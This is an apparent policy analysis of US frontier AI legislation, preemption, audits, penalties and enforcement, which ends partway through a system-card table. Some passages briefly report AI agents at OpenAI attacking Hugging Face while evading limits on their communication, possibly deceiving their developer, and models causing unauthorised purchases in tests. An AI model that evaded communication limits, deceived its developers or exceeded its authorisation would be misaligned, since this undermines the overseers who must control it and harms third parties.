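Those two members were Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. Their discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, would have barred states for three years from "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but states could still have regulated how people used the models. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) lists two technology trade groups among the draft's supporters, and Public Citizen, Public Knowledge and the AFL-CIO among the critics of its preemption clause. In a joint letter, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states also opposed the clause.

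The sponsors then moved the safety provisions into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), which tracks the congressional record, dates the bill's introduction to 23 July. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) dates it to June, when the sponsors released the earlier draft.

The bill would preempt state law only on disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and incident reporting. Most of AB 2013 would probably survive, because few of its twelve items concern catastrophic risk. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the narrower scope persuaded Public Knowledge to support the bill. But the bill no longer limits preemption to three years, so preemption on those subjects would be permanent. In their section-by-section summary, the sponsors name the California, New York and Illinois frontier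 laws as the preemption's targets.

The preemption clause has two drafting problems. First, it would stop states from enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers, and California could argue that SB 53's obligations are not new because the law has been in force since January 2026. Second, the clause has no start date, so it would apply as soon as the bill became law, while large developers would have a year to publish a safety framework. If the president signed the bill on 1 March 2027, California could lose its power to enforce its framework rules that day, and the federal rules might not apply until 1 March 2028. Congress could avoid this gap by delaying preemption until the federal duties begin.

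On 19 November, after Democrats won both chambers of the next Congress, Trahan published an outline of a new version of the bill with floor preemption, which would override weaker state laws but keep those that protect the public more than the bill does. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might proceed without him.

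If federal law sets a floor that states may exceed, courts need a test for which law is stricter. Suppose a state gives developers 48 hours to report an incident instead of the federal 72, but only requires reports when someone has been hurt. A court that compared the two laws as a whole might strike down the state's, while one that compared them duty by duty could keep the shorter deadline. The simplest solution is to let every state duty stand unless a company can't comply with both laws.

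### What the FRONTIER Act would require

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) divides developers into three tiers. Anyone who trains a model above 10^26 FLOP must publish transparency reports and report critical safety incidents. A developer must also publish a safety framework and pay for an independent audit every year if, over the previous three years, it had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. The top tier starts at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. These tests would cover some companies that the states' $500 million revenue test misses, though a well-funded laboratory with no sales would still avoid the duties of the top two tiers.

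The annual audit checks whether a company follows its own framework. Top-tier companies would also need an assessment at least every six months from a government-licensed organisation. The assessor would decide whether the company's safeguards are adequate, which the bill defines as making a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. That is much harder to judge than compliance with a framework, because there is no agreed way to weigh faster medical research against a small chance of a pandemic. The company would have 14 days to explain how it will correct any weakness, and the assessor would have another seven to judge whether the plan is good enough.

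Developers would report incidents to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The 72-hour and 24-hour deadlines match those in New York and Illinois, but the definition of an incident is wider. Stolen weights and loss of control would count even if nobody was hurt. OpenAI would therefore probably have had to report the attack on Hugging Face as a loss of control, whether or not its agents had deceived it. Companies would also have to give the Under Secretary unredacted copies of their public documents, which no state requires.

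*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the Under Secretary could raise the thresholds for coverage but not lower them. The Under Secretary would therefore be unable to extend the law to a dangerous model trained with less than 10^26 FLOP.

The bill's most drastic power would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would last up to 45 days. The company would have ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary would then have 30 days to hold it and decide. If both used all their time, the Secretary would have five days left to issue a final order, which would last 90 days and could be renewed. Courts couldn't review a provisional order until a final one followed, except on constitutional claims. Disobeying either kind of order could cost a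 company $10 million a day.

A mistaken order could therefore keep a product off the market for weeks before a judge considered the evidence. In return, the bill would stop every other federal official, including the president, from restricting a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. If officials had given that reason for their June 2026 order on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, they would have had to use this procedure.

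### The other federal proposals

Most of the competing proposals would require less testing and more disclosure to consumers, or have not yet become bills.

| Proposal | What developers would disclose | Who would enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Safety frameworks, model reports and audit results in public; incidents and internal-use risks in confidence | US attorney general, and state attorneys general who opt in |
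| AI Systems Transparency Act | What data models collect, safeguards for users, and measures against misuse and dangerous operation | Federal Trade Commission |
| AI Foundation Model Transparency Act | Training data sources, training compute, intended purposes, and precautions on sensitive subjects | Federal Trade Commission |
| Cantwell's framework | Serious safety and security incidents | Federal government, with details left to legislation |

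The AI Systems Transparency Act comes from two Democratic senators, Chris Coons and Brian Schatz, and two Republicans, Katie Britt and James Lankford. *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026) reported its release on 24 September. WGMD's *Senator Coons Joins Bipartisan Effort to Increase AI Transparency* says the bill covers both open and closed models and would require companies to update their disclosures after substantial changes.

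Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, sponsors the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act with Republican Mike Lawler and Democrat Sara Jacobs. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would write the detailed rules. FedScoop's *Lawmakers want FTC to take on 'black box' AI foundation models* reports that companies would have to publish how much computing power they used in training. Outsiders could then check which models exceed a compute threshold, which they can't do under the state laws. But the bill exempts fully open-source models, and the FTC would have to give companies at least two weeks' notice before enforcing the rules.

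The FTC suits these two bills better than it would suit the FRONTIER Act, because it has long experience punishing companies for deceiving customers but much less experience judging whether a test for biological weapons was any good.

Senator Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, published six principles for regulating frontier AI on 7 October, including mandatory safety standards and continuous independent testing (Stiffler, 2026, *Sen. Maria Cantwell outlines six-point plan to regulate frontier AI*). Developers would also have to report loss of control over agents, dangerous hacking abilities, failures of critical safeguards and unsafe self-improvement, according to Crowell & Moring. Requiring developers to report a dangerous ability before anyone has used it would go further than any current state law.

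Jacobs and Beyer have since joined Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, in a broader plan. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs announced it on 19 November in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The outline does not create duties that companies must follow or courts can enforce, so it will matter which disclosures the sponsors require, and who enforces them, once they turn it into a bill.

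Anthropic has also circulated a draft bill that would override some state laws on disclosure, evaluation and incidents, and require the government to persuade a federal judge before halting a model, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, considers the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an outline that includes government authority to block unsafe models.

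### One national standard or many state laws

Technology companies argue that they can't easily serve a national market under 50 sets of rules. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, told a Washington panel on 1 December that states could define AI products differently. He said the cost would fall hardest on small businesses, some of which might leave a state. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports that Schruers wants harmonised rules more than preemption itself.

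CCIA also produced the estimate that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Its chief economist, Trevor Wagener, published it in November 2025. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that Wagener expects from faster adoption of AI. More than 90 per cent of the saving therefore depends on CCIA's assumptions about how much faster companies would adopt AI without state laws and how much they would gain from it.

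The estimate also concerns state AI laws in general, and CCIA counted 131 enacted in 2025 alone. Legislators can learn very little from it about frontier disclosure, where the three main state laws use nearly the same definitions and apply to a handful of very large companies. Those companies face some duplication, such as reporting one incident to three states. But California's SB 53 already lets the state accept an equivalent or stricter federal incident report instead of its own, and other states could do the same without giving up their power to legislate.

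The main argument for state laws is that Congress has not passed a federal one. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, told the December panel that states can test different approaches for Congress to copy. Illinois's outside audits are one such test. Fiefia's own bill, HB 286, would have required safety plans and incident reports from frontier developers in Utah. It died in the state senate after the White House called it "unfixable" (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026).

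In September, a coalition of advocacy groups asked the Senate for federal standards that leave states free to set stricter ones. In their letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), they argue that Congress should not replace strong state laws with weaker federal ones. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), which campaigns for privacy and civil liberties, thinks Congress should match the strongest state protections. Courts could then resolve any direct conflict under ordinary preemption rules.

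The federal government does have advantages. It has classified information about weapons, and a cyberattack by an AI agent doesn't stop at a state border. Fiefia himself told the panel that Congress should deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines. That is a good reason for a federal law, but not for a permanent ceiling, which would prevent states from correcting a weak federal rule that Congress might not revisit for years. A federal floor keeps the federal advantages, though it means some duplicate paperwork.

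### What can pass

As of 4 December 2026, none of these proposals had become law. The current Congress ends on 3 January, and any bill it hasn't passed will have to be introduced again. According to Saxena, Obernolte had hoped for a committee hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a floor vote on a combined AI package in December.

Lau and colleagues report that Democrats will hold 56 of the 100 Senate seats and at least 259 in the House. Even if every Democrat supported a bill, it would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes needed to end a filibuster. President Trump opposes binding AI rules, as Wiblin notes in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*. Overriding his veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives, so 11 Republican senators and about 31 House Republicans would have to join every Democrat. Wiblin thinks a strong bill is unlikely to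 win that many Republicans, though narrower measures such as incident reporting might.

The White House has asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard", so the president might sign a bill with light duties and a ceiling on state rules. Democrats have less reason to accept such a bill now, since the state laws stay in force if Congress does nothing. Neither Fiefia nor Butler expected a comprehensive federal law within a year.

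### Compelled speech

Courts can also strike down state laws. The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people and companies speak. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court allowed governments to require "purely factual and uncontroversial" statements from businesses about their services, if the requirement is reasonable and not too burdensome. Courts are much stricter when a law makes a company give its opinion on a disputed subject.

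A 2022 California law required large social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation. In September 2024, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, found in *X Corp. v. Bonta* that this requirement probably violated the First Amendment by compelling speech on controversial subjects. California settled in February 2025 and agreed not to enforce the requirement. The law still requires companies to publish their terms of service.

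In August 2024, the same court had ruled in *NetChoice v. Bonta* that California probably couldn't make online businesses write reports on whether their services might expose children to harmful content. That requirement is closer to the frontier laws, which also make companies assess their own products. A developer could argue that whether its model poses a catastrophic risk is a matter of disputed opinion. The state would reply that weapons and cyberattacks are not political topics, and that SB 53 requires the company to describe its own tests and decisions.

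The Ninth Circuit has since been more favourable to disclosure. In August 2025, in *PhRMA v. Stolfi*, it upheld an Oregon law that requires drug companies to report how they set prices, even though drug pricing is a political subject. Legislators can lower the legal risk further by asking for facts, such as the test used, the score and the action taken, rather than requiring a company to declare its model dangerous or adopt the state's view of AI risk. They can also have companies send material that involves more judgement to a regulator in confidence, so that companies don't have to publish opinions.

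A federal disclosure law would face the same First Amendment challenge, which adds a risk to ceiling preemption. *Congress moves at tech pace* warns that the FRONTIER Act does not link its preemption to its disclosure duties. If a court struck down the duties and left the preemption in place, companies would have no duty to disclose to anyone. Congress could prevent this by adding a sentence that ends the preemption wherever a court blocks the federal duty that replaced a state one.

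### Trade secrets and xAI's lawsuit

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes, and the Supreme Court decided in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that such property can include trade secrets. Whether the government must pay depends mostly on what the company had reason to expect when it handed over the information. If the government promised secrecy and then published the data, it may owe compensation.

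A state can lose even if it made no such promise. Massachusetts once required tobacco companies to list the ingredients of each brand so that officials could publish them. In 2002, in *Philip Morris v. Reilly*, a federal appeals court struck down the requirement because it would have destroyed the value of secret recipes. AI developers make a similar argument about how they choose and filter their training data.

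xAI made that argument when it sued California over AB 2013 in December 2025. It also claimed that the law compelled speech and was too vague. In March 2026, a federal district judge, Jesus Bernal, refused to suspend the law while the case continued. He accepted that details of datasets could be trade secrets in principle, but found that xAI had argued largely in generalities and hadn't shown what was distinctive about its own data. He also found that the law probably didn't make the company express opinions about its data. The ruling was preliminary, so a later court could still decide for xAI.

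AB 2013's vague wording may have helped California defend the law. Companies can't easily argue that it destroys trade secrets when OpenAI has answered it without naming a dataset. A more useful law would require more detail and therefore face a stronger challenge. Legislators can reduce that risk by having companies mark redactions in the public version and give officials the full version in confidence. The law should also specify what officials may publish and give a company time to object before they release anything it has marked as secret.

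### Interstate commerce and the executive order

Courts also read the Constitution as barring states from discriminating against or unduly burdening interstate trade, even where Congress has passed no law. Perault and Ramaswamy rely on this rule when they object to state AI laws. The Supreme Court's latest major ruling on it, *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), favours the states. The court upheld a California law that bans the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, although nearly all the affected farms were in other states. It refused to strike the law down merely because the law changed how businesses operated elsewhere.

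A disclosure law is easier to defend in court if it treats local and outside companies alike, applies to models offered or used in the state, and states in its findings how it benefits residents. New York's law requires a connection to the state, which helps. A law that regulated a model with no users, staff or computers in the state would be easier to challenge.

The Trump administration has made this argument part of its policy. Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, created a Justice Department task force solely to challenge state AI laws. It also denies states with "onerous" AI laws the federal broadband money left over after paying for new networks. But an executive order can't repeal a state law, so the administration has to win in court, persuade Congress, or find an existing federal law that displaces the state's.

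It is trying the last of these through the FTC, which in July 2026 proposed a policy statement under which federal law would override state AI laws, such as Colorado's, wherever they conflicted. EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). A policy statement only explains how an agency interprets the law, and a judge can disagree with that interpretation.

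No court has ruled on the administration's theory. The closest case was in Colorado, where xAI and the Justice Department challenged a 2024 law on AI systems used in decisions such as hiring and lending. In May 2026, before any ruling, the state replaced that law with one based mainly on giving people notice. Colorado's legislators had already postponed the original law, so the lawsuits may not have caused the change. A state can't protect its broadband money by careful drafting, because federal officials decide which laws are onerous. But it can include a severability clause, which provides that if a court strikes down one duty, the others stay in force.

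## Checking disclosures through audits and penalties

Someone has to check that companies follow disclosure rules, whether a state or Congress writes them. Suppose a developer publishes this statement: "We test every model for biological risk before release, and this one stayed below our threshold." The easiest thing to check is whether the company published the statement where the law requires it. Checking whether staff ran the test before the release date is harder, because only internal records can show that. The hardest thing to check is whether the model was in fact below the threshold, which requires testing it again, preferably with people who try harder than the company did.

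Anyone can check online whether a company has published a document. The AI Accountability Lab did this for European training summaries and couldn't find 46 of them. The other checks need legal powers or the company's consent.

| Rule | Did the company publish? | Did it do what it said? | Is the safety claim true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California and New York | The state can sue if not | The state can sue if not, but no outsider has to check | The state can sue over a materially false or misleading claim |
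| Illinois | The state can sue if not | An outside auditor checks every year from 2028 | As in California, though an auditor might look into it |
| EU AI Act | The AI Office can fine a company that doesn't | The AI Office can demand documents | The AI Office can test the model |
| White House accord | No duty to publish | An outside auditor or evaluator checks | No duty to check |

The state laws have a good-faith exception, so a developer that honestly relied on a poor test can be wrong about its model without breaking the law. The EU's AI Office can request access to a model, including its source code, and appoint independent experts to evaluate it. It may do so when a company's documents aren't enough to determine whether the company complies, or to investigate a systemic risk.

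### An Illinois audit, step by step

Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* points out that Illinois requires annual independent audits, while California and New York don't. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) presents the audit requirement as part of a wider shift from self-reported compliance to verification.

A large frontier developer must hire an auditor every year from 1 January 2028, or from 90 days after it first qualifies as one if that is later. The Illinois act does not include a list of approved auditors, but it requires "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. An accounting firm that has subcontracted such experts might therefore qualify. The act sets no deadline for finishing the audit, so a company that hired its auditor in December 2028 could publish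 its first report well into 2029.

An auditor and a developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the audit fee can't depend on the result. The act doesn't define a financial interest, so it is unclear whether a firm that sells security advice to a developer could also audit it. The act also doesn't prevent a developer from replacing an auditor who wrote a critical report.

The auditor then examines the evidence. Suppose the developer's framework promises that a senior safety officer will approve each release after reading the biological test results. For each of the year's releases, the auditor could compare the dates when the test finished, the officer approved the release, and the model went live. The act entitles her to all "materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, but it doesn't mention interviewing the officer or running the model, so she should settle both before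 signing the contract. If the company bars her from taking notes, she may struggle to show later how she reached her conclusions.

The audit covers only the section of the act on frameworks, transparency reports and internal-use summaries, and incident reporting is in another section. An auditor would therefore check whether the company followed the incident procedure in its own framework, but not necessarily whether it reported incidents to the state within 72 hours. Legislators could fix this by extending the audit to the whole act.

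An auditor could argue that she has to check whether the company's safety claims are true, because the audited section also bans false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Companies will probably resist that reading, because the act's list of what the report must contain focuses on compliance and internal controls.

In the report, the auditor states whether the company "substantially complied", describes any material deviations and the reasons for them, and recommends improvements. She also explains her methods, lists the staff who took part, and discloses conflicts of interest. If the safety officer approved one model two days after its release, the auditor should report it but could still find substantial compliance.

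Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency agency and attorney general. It doesn't have to follow the report's recommendations. An unfavorable report would give the attorney general a good starting point for a case that the company had violated its framework, though the report isn't a violation in itself.

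### California's rules for auditors

On 9 September 2026 California enacted two laws about AI auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405. Neither requires a developer to hire one.

SB 813 sets up a voluntary state designation for auditors, which it calls "independent verification organizations". The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria for designation. The agency must consider whether an applicant can assess the risks of AI systems, employs qualified people and manages its conflicts of interest. It must also write procedures for suspending or removing organisations that misrepresent their work or let their own cybersecurity lapse. Designated organisations may charge the companies they assess market rates. Each must report to the agency and the legislature every year on its methods and any relevant changes in its funding.

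According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an earlier version of the bill would have required courts to presume that a company sued for injury or property damage had taken reasonable care if an approved private body had certified its model. The plaintiff could have tried to rebut the presumption. Under the final law, an audit that follows the state's standards is only relevant evidence. This removes the risk that companies would shop for the most lenient certifier to get the legal protection, but it also leaves them with less to gain from an audit.

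BSA, a software industry group, called the scheme premature because California has no general requirement for private companies to have their AI audited. But if the state waited for such a requirement before writing audit criteria, the first audits would take place without any, which is roughly the situation in Illinois now.

From 1 January 2029, AB 1405 requires auditors to join a public register before selling or conducting an audit of the internal controls an AI system needs to comply with state law (full text in CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). An applicant must supply its name, its certifications, the laws it audits under, a description of up to 500 words and its standard procedures. The law has no entrance test, and the register must carry a notice that the state doesn't endorse anyone on it.

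The conduct rules are more demanding. Auditors can't assess systems they helped to build. A former employee of the developer who had a significant role in the audited work must wait 12 months before joining the audit. Audit staff can't negotiate for a job with the developer during an audit. Earlier versions also banned them from taking such a job for 12 months afterwards, but that ban was removed, so they can begin talks the day after the audit ends.

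AB 1405 also addresses incomplete audits more directly than the Illinois act does. The auditor's report must describe anything within the audit's scope that she didn't assess, and any important gaps in her access, so a reader could tell a clean result from an incomplete one. Unfortunately, the auditor doesn't have to give the report to anyone except the company that paid for it. Members of the public can report an auditor's misconduct to the state, but they will rarely have seen her work.

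Audits in Illinois begin on the day California's criteria for verification organisations are due, and a year before California's register opens. So neither Californian scheme will have had much time to influence the first Illinois auditors.

### Voluntary audits and embedded evaluators

The federal government has no audit law and relies instead on a promise from companies. The accord that President Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026 is one page long, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The accord describes four layers of control. A company monitors its models for problems such as hacking, and an internal team makes sure the monitoring works. An independent auditor or evaluator then assesses whether the controls "are operating as intended", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord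 Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. Finally, an independent committee of the board receives everyone's reports and ensures that the company fixes any problems.

The audit would test whether a company's controls work as designed, but not whether the design is good enough. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord establishes no common auditor or single testing method. The auditor's findings go to the board committee, and none of the four layers includes publication, so a company could keep its promise in full without outsiders learning what the auditor found.

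Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" in the deal and asks who audits the auditors. Her question is fair, although her firm sells accredited AI assessments and would benefit if companies had to buy them. The signatories themselves accept that turning the four steps into law may make sense as the technology develops. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute wants audits to be compulsory for every frontier developer, and AP quoted the institute's Nat Purser as saying that more powerful models are harder to oversee.

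Anthropic and OpenAI have made a more ambitious promise, to embed outside evaluators in their companies. Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to this on 12 September in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it. An annual auditor reads records months after the event, whereas an embedded evaluator could watch a model during training. At OpenAI in May and June 2026, such an evaluator might have noticed, before agents attacked Hugging Face, that they were getting around the limits on their communication.

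American regulators have long stationed examiners inside the largest banks. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to review how it had supervised banks before the financial crisis. He found that its staff had been too deferential to the banks and too reluctant to speak up. An evaluator who shares an office with an AI developer's engineers, and hopes to stay there, would be under similar pressure to defer. Rotating evaluators every year or two would help.

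The value of the promise depends on its terms. An embedded evaluator should be able to see unreleased models, choose what to investigate and warn a regulator without the company's permission. The company shouldn't be able to dismiss her for what she finds. There is little public evidence so far of how either company's arrangement works in practice. The coalition letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) called the recent commitments a step forward, but warned that they "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". For example, when OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research to study the Hugging Face attack, it chose the dates they examined.

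### What happens when companies pay their auditors

Under the Illinois act, a developer chooses and pays its own auditor, and California's new laws allow the same. An auditor who wants next year's contract has a reason to be lenient, even if this year's fee is guaranteed. Economists have tested how much this incentive matters in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution.

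Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan published the results in 2013. Working with the state's pollution regulator, they randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. Plants in the control group kept choosing and paying their own auditors. For the other group, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other technicians repeated the measurements at some of the plants. In the second year, the researchers also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

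In the control group, which kept the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the soot and dust in chimney gases. Repeat measurements showed that 59 per cent did. Suspiciously many of the auditors' readings fell just below the legal limit. Under the new rules, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to pass a plant that was over the limit. Some audit firms worked in both groups and reported more honestly when the plant didn't choose and pay them, so a lack of skill can't explain the false readings.

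Pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations among plants under the new rules, a modest average effect that came mostly from the dirtiest plants. The researchers changed several things together, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from random assignment, central payment or repeat measurements.

Illinois could adapt the whole package. Large developers will already share the cost of running the state's programme through a fee, which the legislature could extend to cover audits. The state would assign an auditor to each company and send a second team to repeat part of the auditor's work, such as checking one in five release approvals. A company could object to its auditor for a stated reason, such as a link with a competitor.

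The same approach would probably work less well for frontier AI companies than it did in Gujarat. A technician can repeat a pollution reading with the same instrument and compare it with a fixed legal limit. Frontier developers write their own limits, and two competent teams can get different results from the same model. Random assignment also works better with hundreds of plants and plenty of auditors than with a handful of companies. Gujarat's regulator could also shut down a plant that broke the rules, which gave owners a much stronger reason to care what an honest auditor reported.

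### Few auditors and no agreed standard

Most people who know how to test a frontier model work for developers, government institutes or a few small organisations such as METR and Apollo Research. Accounting firms have far more staff and know how to check whether a company follows its procedures, but few of their staff could judge a test of a model's biological weapons risk. Audit teams should therefore include both kinds of expert. AB 1405 makes such teams easier to assemble because licensed accountants who follow their profession's rules automatically meet many of the bill's requirements. The risk is that accountants will lead these teams and focus on procedures, which they know best.

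Strict independence rules make the shortage worse. Barring anyone who worked on the audited systems in the past year excludes some of the best-qualified people, but without that rule they could judge work they helped to produce. Small evaluators often depend on developers for access to models or free use of them, and Illinois should specify whether such help counts as a financial interest. If it does, the state may need to pay for access itself, or some of the most capable evaluators couldn't take part. Ziosi and colleagues conclude that California needs to strengthen its assessment ecosystem. Public grants for training evaluators would be one way to do this.

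Illinois tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Accountants have detailed standards for planning an audit and documenting the evidence, as well as accounting rules that define a correct set of accounts. Frontier safety has no equivalent of those accounting rules, so an auditor has to measure the company against its own framework. Breaches are harder to find when that framework is vaguer.

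Annual audits could therefore reward vagueness, unless auditors say which promises were too vague to check. Legislators could require every audit report to list those promises. A company would then have some reason to write a more precise framework, since readers would see if its clean result covered only, say, 12 of its 30 commitments.

A developer might follow a precise framework, running the promised test on time, recording a score below its threshold, obtaining the right signature and passing its audit, even though the test was too weak to reveal the danger. To catch this, the auditor would need to repeat at least one important test with her own methods. That would make audits slower and more expensive, and no test can prove that a model is safe, but without it an audit shows the public only that the company followed its procedures.

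### What a fine costs a developer

| Law | Maximum fine | Share of $20 billion in annual revenue |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 0.005% |
| New York and Illinois, first violation | $1 million | 0.005% |
| New York and Illinois, later violations | $3 million each | 0.015% |
| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 3%, or $600 million |

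A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million, New York's maximum fine for a first violation, about every 26 minutes. The bill that the state's legislators passed in 2025 allowed fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million after that, but Governor Hochul's amendments reduced them to $1 million and $3 million.

The effect of a fine depends partly on what a company might gain by breaking the rule. Suppose a tenth of the $20 billion depends on a new model, and finishing a promised safety test would delay its release by a week. The delay would cost about $38 million in sales. A company that thought only about money would skip the test even if it were certain to pay the $1 million. With a possible fine of $600 million, finishing the test would be cheaper if the chance of paying the full amount were above roughly 6 per cent.

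That comparison is incomplete. Some of the sales counted as lost would only be delayed, a lawsuit brings legal costs and bad publicity, and many employees would object to breaking the law. SB 53 doesn't say how to count violations, so a court might also find several in one release, such as a missed test and a misleading report about it. Still, state fines are so small that, at least for the richest developers, they can deter violations only through embarrassment.

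A fine based on revenue would fix the problem of scale. Legislators could also set a daily penalty that runs until the company corrects the violation, which would discourage it from treating the fine as a fee. Illinois already does this for registration violations, at $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year. A much higher daily rate for skipping a safety test would be more useful. But companies will fight very large fines for years and may write even vaguer frameworks to avoid them.

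### Enforcement so far

The first prominent complaint under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first it treated as having "High" cybersecurity ability. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI's framework required additional safeguards against such a model deceiving or undermining its developer. OpenAI hadn't put those safeguards in place.

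OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with the law. According to Fortune, the company said its framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require these safeguards only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI said it had seen no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had this ability.

To settle the dispute over whether OpenAI did what it said, a court would first have to decide what the framework meant. If a company's own reading of an unclear promise always prevailed, the duty to comply with a framework would mean very little. It would be fairer to read unclear wording as an ordinary reader would have understood it before the release, since the company wrote it and could have been more precise. An independent auditor could have pointed out the ambiguity before the model came out, but California doesn't require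 one.

The attorney general's office said it couldn't confirm or deny any investigation. No fine under SB 53 appears to have become public by early December. Only the attorney general can bring a case under the law, so the Midas Project can't use it to sue OpenAI. The attorney general has sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face, but that case concerns actual damage to another company, which is easier to show in court than a missing safeguard.

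In Europe, the rules for general-purpose models have been enforceable since August 2026. The AI Office normally starts with a request for information, and a company that sends incorrect or misleading answers can be fined for that alone. Some of the training summaries that the AI Accountability Lab couldn't find may not be due yet, because models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

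The European Commission doesn't appear to have fined any developer under these rules yet, which is unsurprising after four months. Its case against X under the Digital Services Act took two years to produce a fine. At that speed, a developer could release several new models before learning whether its disclosures for the first one had broken the law.

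## Reading a safety report and finding what it leaves out

An investigation can take years. In the meantime, customers, journalists and legislators have to judge a model mainly from what its developer publishes. The developer also writes the summary at the front of its system card, so a careful reader checks that summary against the results behind it. Six questions help:

1. Which version of the model did the testers use?
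2. Which safeguards did they leave on?
3. Who ran the test, and who could stop them publishing the result?
4. How hard did they try to bring out the model's abilities?
5. What result would have counted as dangerous, and who chose that threshold?
6. What did nobody test?

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is good to practise on because it is detailed and several outside groups tested the same model. OpenAI published the card on 3 September, when it began releasing Astra. Astra is the first OpenAI model to reach "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top level in the company's safety framework.

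### One system card, question by question

The card covers several versions of Astra, so a result for one version may not hold for the model customers use. Apollo Research tested a "near-final, representative version", while OpenAI ran some of its most sensitive biology tests on a "helpful-only" version that would not refuse requests. OpenAI also amended the card on 9, 22 and 29 September. It corrected health scores that a misconfiguration had distorted, removed a comparison chart and added warnings about the limits of its alignment tests. Anyone who quotes the card should therefore note the date of their copy.

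Safeguards can change how large an improvement looks. OpenAI placed its models in simulated workplaces with email, browsers and sales software, and counted unintended outcomes such as leaked data or unauthorised purchases. Astra caused them in 3.4 per cent of cases and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in 18.8 per cent, more than five times the rate. When OpenAI added its standard instructions on when to ask the user first, the rates were 3.0 and 8.0 per cent, a difference of less than three times. Users get those instructions by default, so the second comparison is the better guide to what they would notice. The first is more useful for judging what the model does when a customer removes the instructions.

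OpenAI ran many of the tests itself. Outside groups ran others, but OpenAI controls the card that reports their findings. Even a separate publication may need the developer's approval. METR (2026) disclosed that its June post on GPT-5.6 Sol needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal staff. METR did not change its conclusions as a result, but it acknowledged that OpenAI could legally have blocked any that depended on confidential information. It warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

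Apollo Research had three days to test Astra for deception and sabotage, and could read the model's written reasoning on two of those days. Three days may be enough to find a problem, but finding none is weak evidence that there isn't one. OpenAI likewise describes its own capability results as a lower bound. AISI has found that an agent's measured capability changes when it is allowed more computing power. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks a capability, unless the developer also reports the time, number of attempts and computing power allowed.

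For biological risk, OpenAI rates a model "High" if it could give novices meaningful help in creating a known severe threat. It uses four written tests, with thresholds based on human experts' scores.

| Test | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct | OpenAI's threshold |
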